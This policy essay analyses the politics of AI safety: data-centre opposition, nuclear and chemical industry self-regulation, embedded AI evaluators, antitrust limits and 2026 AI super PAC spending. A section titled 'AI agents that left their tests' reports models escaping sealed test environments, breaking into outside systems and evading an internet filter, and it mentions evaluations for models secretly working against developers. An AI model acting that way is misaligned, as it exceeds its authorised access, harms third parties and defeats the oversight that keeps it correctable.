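Opinion surveys suggest that the campaigns have many potential supporters. Tom's Hardware cites an Ipsos survey from late 2025 in which nearly half of Americans did not want a new data centre. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development.

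Such answers take no effort to give, so they don't show how many people would vote or campaign on the issue. They also combine very different worries. Someone may be concerned about AI because of jobs, fake videos, children's schoolwork or a catastrophe, and a law that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others. When a data centre is proposed, this vague unease becomes a yes-or-no question before a local council, which is much easier to organise around.

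### Does slower building make AI safer?

Opponents of the SST objected to the sonic boom, which no supersonic flight could avoid. By contrast, a data centre's noise and water use have very little to do with how dangerous its AI models are. A company can install quieter fans, recycle its cooling water, pay for new power lines and compensate its neighbours. That may satisfy most residents, but the company will still train the same model.

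If the town still refuses, the company may build elsewhere. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and opposition keeps it 20% below what companies had planned. The companies would reach any given level about four months late. If they rebuilt three-quarters of the missing capacity elsewhere, the shortfall would be 5% and the delay less than a month. Similarly, despite opposition to genetically modified crops in Europe, farmers in the Americas went on growing modified soya, and Europe kept importing it to feed its animals.

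A four-month delay could still be useful if it gave safety knowledge time to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But safety researchers need computers too, and a company that runs short of them may cut the researchers' share before the share that serves paying customers. A shortage also hurts newcomers more than companies that have already built. That could leave fewer teams in the race, which usually lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it also protects the leading companies from competition.

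A town could try to address the danger directly by making safety tests a condition of a data centre's permit. But few councils have anyone who could judge such tests, and the company might train its most dangerous model in another data centre. A national government could attach the same condition to every large data centre in the country and hire people who understand the results.

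## Industries that police their own members

Companies that fear protests, lawsuits and new laws have to worry about their competitors' mistakes as well as their own. Voters and officials often can't tell a careful reactor owner from a careless one, so after an accident at one plant, all owners can lose permits and face stricter rules.

Suppose an industry is worth $100 billion, and a serious accident at any firm would cut the value of every firm by a fifth. A precaution that lowers one firm's chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $200 million to the industry. If the industry has 50 equal firms, the firm that takes the precaution gets only $4 million of that, so it won't spend $30 million on the precaution, even though its rivals would gain $196 million. If there were only five equal firms, the precaution would be worth $40 million to each, and each would pay the $30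 million without any agreement.

The 50 firms would all be better off if they agreed to take the precaution, because each would spend $30 million and gain $200 million. But a firm that joins the agreement and secretly skips the precaution saves $30 million and loses only $4 million. To deter this, the other firms have to detect cheating and impose a penalty worth more than $26 million. Inspections and punishments also take money and effort, and every firm would rather leave them to the others.

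Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of adverse selection. The worst firms have the most to gain from a group's good name, so they may be the most eager to join. An association that imposes strict rules also risks losing members, who can benefit from its lobbying without belonging to it. Nash studied associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

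### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They caught the mistake in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so nothing serious happened. But nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

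The accident also hurt other companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily shut down similar reactors owned by other utilities and stopped issuing new operating licences for months. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, counts 100 plants cancelled after the accident, though many would probably have been cancelled anyway because demand for electricity was weak.

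After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in December 1979. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, credits industry leaders who acted within six months of the accident, while Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a recommendation by President Carter's commission on the accident. No law required utilities to join, but every utility with a reactor did.

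INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work, interview them and look for bad habits. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It also accredits training, sends help to weak plants and analyses mishaps so that operators at every plant learn about near misses like the one at Davis-Besse.

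Once a year, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of their plants in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives with the lowest-ranked plants have to face colleagues whose own companies could suffer for their carelessness. A plant outside INPO would also be almost impossible to insure, according to the commentator Devanney.

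In 1979, reactor owners had much more to lose from the public turning against nuclear power altogether than from helping to pay for another company's accident. Devanney thinks the industry organised because the Price-Anderson Act had made owners each other's insurers, but an owner's share of the payment was at most $5 million per reactor.

The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title describes how the executives came to see themselves. Rees calls the system "communitarian regulation", in which members of a group hold each other to shared standards. He also considers the government regulator important to the system, and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates why. INPO criticised the plant for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president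 told the owner that its senior management was to blame, and this peer pressure helped to remove its two top executives the following year.

### What else could explain the improvement

American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns by emergency systems fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. These shutdowns are a better measure of safety than output is, because each one means that something went wrong.

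INPO was one of several changes after the accident. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* emphasises the NRC's own reforms. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movement, whose activists learned to identify each plant's faults, and then stricter enforcement. Economic changes also mattered. Many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought almost half of the reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked these changes to a 10% improvement in operating efficiency.

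The timing helps a little in separating these causes. Most of the rise in output came after 1990, which fits the commercial explanation better. Shutdowns declined mainly in the 1980s, when both INPO and the NRC were putting pressure on the plants. The effects of those two are hard to separate because every utility belonged to INPO and answered to the NRC, so no plants were under only one of them.

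In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without discovering the damage.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them. INPO and the NRC still work closely, and together they prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the government's account of nuclear safety under an international treaty.

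### Responsible Care

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster made the public more afraid of chemical companies in general. A few years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care.

Members had to commit to six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution and accident prevention. But they reported on their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks or set explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes. Cunningham (1994) was already warning in *Policing Pollution* that collective action problems weakened the programme.

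King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in a federal register where factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. A factory that released 150 tonnes when similar ones released 100 was therefore dirty for its type, even if a larger factory released more.

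On average, members polluted more for their type than non-members, which is consistent with adverse selection. It could also mean that companies with bad records had more reason to improve. But King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Pollution from the industry as a whole was falling, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

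The comparison relies on factories' own reports of their releases, and some may have reported more honestly than others. If Responsible Care also led non-members to clean up, the comparison would underestimate the program's benefit.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. If both estimates are right, companies policed the danger that could hurt the whole industry. An explosion can make national news and frighten people who live near any chemical plant, while few people notice when a factory's emissions fall too slowly.

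By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. King looks back on the research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* and mentions a government report that credited the research with helping to improve the programme. He concludes that such programmes need an outside threat, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules.

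INPO had all of these from the start, and it had a few dozen members instead of nearly two hundred. With only two cases, one can't tell which difference mattered most. People who praise INPO often overlook that most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, which could share what they knew without helping a competitor take their customers.

The commission that investigated BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry created a safety centre the next year, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby. INPO does not lobby, so it has less reason to play down its own industry's faults.

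### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 AI agents from more than one company got into outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, then got into the systems of real organisations (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two of its outside testing partners had also seen models exceed the intended limits of a test.

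Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around an internet filter, and the company again paused training and other work with its most capable models. These pauses were probably expensive, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to restart.

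An accident at one AI company would only partly threaten the others. A disaster could bring strict laws for all of them, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating the whole industry. But the companies compete directly, and customers worried about one company's model can switch to another's, so a smaller accident might help a rival. OpenAI's sales don't seem to have suffered from the break-in, since they rose quickly in the following weeks, according to press reports.

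### Outsiders inside the companies

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, he promised as a first step to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise that day and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

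| | What it asks of companies | Who checks | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training pauses** | Nothing beyond what each company chooses | The company itself | OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, then paused other work in September |
| **Evaluator pledges** | Access similar to an employee's | Evaluators that each company selects | Broad access for one group at Anthropic; four limited pilots at OpenAI |
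| **White House Accord** | Monitoring, internal controls and an outside auditor or evaluator | The chosen auditor; President Trump said he would name an overseer | Anthropic and OpenAI both link their evaluators to it |

The accord has no penalties, and it gives companies broad discretion over what counts as an independent assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have different arrangements.

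Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, laptops, office space and access broadly similar to what its own risk assessors have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of its models' design. METR may tell the public what kind of material it had to leave out and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

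Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic compares its system to the one for large banks, where government examiners work on site. But those examiners have legal powers, and banks can't choose them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that a firm shouldn't be an AI company's embedded evaluator if it has other significant business with that company.

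OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's safety tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

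These arrangements give less access than Altman promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo can talk freely about substantive matters only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety group, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

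In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce also can't tell the public what it finds about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those are often the newest models, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

Apollo won the right to explain the limits it works under. OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in a conversation with an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

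In early December, Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

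The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

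### How AI compares with reactors

A handful of companies lead AI development, so each has more reason to protect the industry's reputation than one chemical company among hundreds does. AI evaluators also publish their findings, which INPO does not. But the AI arrangements are much weaker in other ways. All the reactor owners fund INPO together, so a plant with a bad grade can't replace its inspectors or negotiate what they may look at. Each AI company chooses its own evaluators, and nobody ranks the companies against each other in front of their chief executives.

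AI evaluators also have a harder job than INPO's inspectors, who had run reactors and knew what a good plant looked like. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to predict from a test how a model will behave outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that test results become less reliable as systems grow more complex.

Above all, no American regulator can close an AI company as the NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Evaluators can embarrass a company but can't stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

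Courts could supply some of the missing pressure. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Voluntary standards may also matter in such cases, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by common practice. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a tugboat owner who lost a case in 1932 because his boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI company that refuses outside evaluation could face a similar argument.

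### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies can still race each other under better inspections, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce. Safety is a poor defence for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members, which the society had defended as a protection against unsafe buildings. The Court said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

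Companies have sometimes cooperated to avoid making their products cleaner. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting they had done so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to slow down AI could likewise keep a company from introducing safety features that it would otherwise have used to win customers.

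The law still allows a company to pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and allows companies to jointly ask the government for a rule. They can usually also share safety research and write common technical standards. Under federal law, courts must weigh the benefits of joint research that companies register with the government, and can award damages only for the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. But a promise not to train models above a certain size is hard to describe as joint research.

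INPO mostly avoids this problem because it tells its members how to run a reactor safely, not how much electricity to sell. A limit on the speed of AI development would restrict what the companies compete on. Congress could exempt a joint slowdown from competition law or set the limit itself, but either measure would have to overcome opposition from people who want no limit.

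## How opponents of safety rules fight

Stopping a safety rule is usually easier than passing one. A bill in the US Congress has to get through committees and both chambers, and then the president has to sign it. If a bill faces five such steps and has a 70% chance of passing each, it becomes law about 17% of the time. Opponents who halve its chance at one step reduce that to 8%, while supporters who make one step certain raise it only to 24%.

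Opponents also gain from delay. The five manufacturers in the first example would pay $400 million a year under the safety rule, so they save that much for every year the legislature waits. A $10 million campaign would be worth the money even with only a one-in-twenty chance of delaying the rule by a year. Such campaigns can delay bad rules as well as good ones, so the methods alone don't show whether the opponents are right.

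### Disputing the science

An industry that disputes the science behind a rule only has to make the evidence look unsettled to legislators who can't judge it themselves. An executive of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

The Global Climate Coalition used this method against limits on greenhouse gases. American companies and trade associations set it up in 1989, a year after the founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Its members included Exxon, Shell, Texaco, the big American carmakers, the American Petroleum Institute and associations of coal companies, electric utilities and railways.

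In the early 1990s the coalition told lawmakers and journalists that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. But in a 1995 draft, its own committee of scientific advisers, led by Leonard Bernstein, a chemical engineer at Mobil, wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied". The draft also reviewed the main arguments of climate sceptics and found them unconvincing. Andrew Revkin reported in The New York Times in 2009 that the coalition's managers had asked for that part to be removed, and that the final version omitted it.

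The same advisers wrote that nobody could yet predict accurately how large the warming would be or when it would come. That doubt was reasonable in 1995, and the coalition could have based an honest argument on it. William O'Keefe, a former chairman, told Revkin that the leaders had not known of any gap between their campaign and their advisers' views. That may be true of some of them, but somebody in the organisation had read the section on the sceptics and wanted it removed.

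In 1996 the coalition accused Benjamin Santer, the lead author of an IPCC chapter, of rewriting it to remove doubts about human influence on the climate. The IPCC replied that he had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as its rules required.

### Jobs and foreign competition

By 1997 the coalition was relying more on economic arguments. Governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, which would require rich countries, but not China or India, to limit their emissions. The coalition and its allies ran a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", and warned drivers that petrol would cost more.

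Forecasts of the Kyoto Protocol's cost to the United States varied enormously. WEFA, an economic consultancy, predicted in 1998 that the treaty would cost 2.4 million American jobs. President Clinton's economic advisers put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year, or about 0.1% of national income. The advisers assumed that American companies could buy cheap emission cuts abroad, and WEFA did not. Few voters could have known that the forecasts differed largely because of this assumption.

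The argument about foreign competition has some merit. If a rule closes a factory in Ohio and a dirtier one opens in a country without limits, workers in Ohio lose their jobs and pollution may even increase. But the size of this effect differs greatly between industries, and opponents have little reason to estimate it carefully.

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so although Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, he never submitted it for a vote. President Bush rejected it in March 2001. In notes for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition that June, the State Department wrote that he had done so "in part, based on input from you".

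The notes are good evidence that the coalition had access to the government, but weaker evidence that it had influence, because officials wrote them as friendly remarks for their guests. The coalition's budget in 1997 was only about $1.7 million, and the miners' union also opposed the treaty. A lobby of that size can hardly have produced a unanimous vote by itself, so it probably strengthened existing opposition.

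### Why members left the climate coalition

BP had left by the time of the Kyoto conference, and Shell followed in 1998. Ford left in December 1999, saying that membership had become an obstacle to its environmental plans. DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors left within the next few months. In 2000 the coalition restricted membership to trade associations, and in 2002 it closed, saying it had served its purpose.

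The departures fit Olson's theory fairly well. A company that left would still benefit if the remaining members defeated the treaty, but it no longer had to defend the coalition to its customers. This mattered more to Ford, which sold cars to people who might care about the climate, than to a coal company, which sold mostly to power stations. By 1999 companies also had little to lose by leaving, because the Senate had already made American approval of the treaty very unlikely.

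Changing evidence and new business plans, such as Shell's plans for natural gas, probably mattered too. But several of the companies that left still belonged to trade associations that opposed the treaty, so their leaving does not show that they had come to want the treaty.

### Supplying what officials don't know

Lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, which would be strange if their main job was to change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) explained this by describing lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator with a small staff can't study every bill, so she relies on friendly lobbyists for research, draft amendments and estimates of who will vote which way. An opponent of a safety rule can therefore help its allies in the legislature fight harder without persuading anyone else.

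Government agencies need information too. Before they make a rule, American agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider the comments anyone sends. Companies could gain an advantage by overwhelming officials with technical material that others could not match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

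Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. All groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues see little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture AI policy through information.

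The result is useful because many people assume the opposite, but it covers only one route to officials. Companies can also explain their views in private meetings, and a company that describes its own unpublished tests has no source to cite. The study measures what officials received, not what they used, and the earlier research it reviews has mixed findings on use. Some studies found that businesses affected final rules more than others did. Another, of 854 rules, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

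### Choosing who decides

Opponents who expect to lose in one place can try to move the decision to another. Tobacco companies struggled to stop local smoking bans in the 1980s and 1990s because campaigners knew their town councillors and the companies could not send lobbyists to every town. The companies asked state legislatures for weaker laws that stopped towns from passing stricter ones. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level.

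The cost of lobbying explains much of why opponents of state safety rules seek a national law that overrides them. If fighting a bill in one state costs $3 million, an industry that faces bills in 30 states needs $90 million. Spending $50 million to get one national law would be cheaper. AI companies that want such a law also have the more respectable reason that 30 different sets of rules are hard to follow. Supporters of safety rules also choose the level of government that suits them, as opponents of data centres do when they go to a town council.

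Some sceptics would rather leave new technologies to the courts. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it. Citing Olson and Stigler, he expects large technology companies to shape such rules in their own favour, and he adds that agencies then find outdated rules hard to change. He says the general law on negligence, fraud and contracts already applies to AI and can develop case by case.

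His argument is strongest for common, moderate harms, because courts see many such cases and the company responsible can usually pay. But a court normally acts only after somebody has been harmed, and a firm that is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense could not pay for a catastrophe.

### Does money win?

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues (2009) found little relation between money and success in lobbying. Their study also suggests that opponents' main advantage is the status quo. The researchers followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed people on every side. On about six in ten of these issues, policy had not changed after four years. Most of the changes that did occur were large.

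The study does not prove that money is unimportant, because existing policy reflects earlier contests, and wealthy groups may already have most of what they want and spend their money defending it. A new technology normally has no safety rule at first, so the status quo favours opponents. Once a rule has passed, the status quo favours its supporters. Opponents of California's SB 53, for instance, now need a new law to repeal it.

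Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 1,779 survey questions about policies proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they compared the views of middle- and high-income people and the positions of major interest groups with what the government did in the next four years. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent people supported, and 18% of those that only one-fifth supported. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people had almost no separate effect.

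Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people mostly wanted the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent group won 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the original model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and argued that its method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens.

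The critics make it hard to say that middle-income people have no influence. But counting majorities treats a narrow disagreement like a wide one, so it may understate the advantage of the affluent. Neither dataset provides much evidence about super PACs, which appeared only after court decisions in 2010. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

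### Two AI networks in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits, Leading the Future and Public First, led the spending on AI in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates had put $133 million into the 2024 elections and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future.

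| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Main named backers** | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally |
| **What it wants** | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Transparency rules for frontier AI companies, limits on chip exports and no override of state laws |
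| **Spending** | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| **The Alex Bores primary** | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit. Both networks have backers with commercial interests. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their firm has billions of dollars in AI companies that new rules could make less profitable. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and rules that bind its rivals would make its own caution less of a commercial disadvantage. The donors on each side may also believe what they say about the public good.

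Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports this condition and a separate $1 million from Amodei. The condition has limited effect because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donations for campaigns. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS (2026).

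Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, less than the two networks' combined total of $117 million. Part of the gap is money spent elsewhere, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Double counting can also inflate totals. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) notes that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it again.

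At first, neither network campaigned mainly on AI. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, whose advertisements had dealt with whatever issues moved local voters. In Texas, Leading the Future praised a Republican lawyer as a "MAGA warrior", and in New York it attacked a Democrat over his former employer's work for the immigration authorities.

### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target, and Public First spent nearly twice as much defending him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. HR NEWS gives a lower figure of $13.2 million for the spending in his support.

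Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39.1% with most of the votes counted. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Because Lasher had these other advantages and the margin was only four points, nobody can tell whether the $8 million decided the result. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him well known as an enemy of the AI industry.

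Leading the Future also gained less from the result than it might seem, because Lasher too had campaigned on AI safety. The spending failed if it was meant to keep a supporter of regulation out of Congress, though it may have warned other politicians against writing AI laws.

The victory also cost the network financial support. After strong objections from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

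### What the win rates leave out

A network can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. If 40 of its 48 candidates have a 97% chance of winning and the other eight have a 50% chance, it should expect about 43 victories even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future's 41 victories are therefore poor evidence that its money worked. Two of its races were still undecided at that count. Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost one of them, in Mississippi (CBS News, *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset*, 2026), so the final number can't be higher than 42.

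Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side with AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. These losses are little evidence about AI money alone, since most of the losing money was the $64 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

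A national swing to the Democrats also decided many races. They gained at least eight Senate seats, and CBS News attributes the Republicans' trouble to an unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters' dislike of data centres may have contributed to Graham's defeat, but Republicans also lost in races where AI was hardly an issue.

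The same caution applies to Public First, whose co-founder Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Democrats were likely to do well in competitive seats that year, and most Republicans that either network backed in the closest races lost.

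Both networks put most of their money into primaries, where it probably has more effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising changed almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election. Primary voters can't simply follow their party, and many know little about the candidates. White's tracker (*Election results*) shows that AI and cryptocurrency spenders achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But super PACs can choose likely winners in primaries too, so the spending may not have caused all of those results.

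Money may influence even candidates who would have won without it, since once elected they may be readier to listen to the donors, or at least to meet them. But Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported with over $2 million in the Florida governor's race, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah and one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails".

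Attack campaigns could have their largest effect on legislators they don't target. If an $8 million campaign against one legislator who wrote an AI law persuades 20 others not to write one, it has cost $400,000 per legislator deterred, and the win rate doesn't include any of those 20. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, said early in 2026 that members of both parties were scared the AI industry would repeat what Fairshake had done.

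After the election, that fear may have faded. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to worry more about voters who want AI rules than about the industry's money, though his own support for such rules may color his prediction. Comparing the AI bills that legislators sponsor before and after the election would give better evidence, although many legislators who stay silent would have done so even without that fear.

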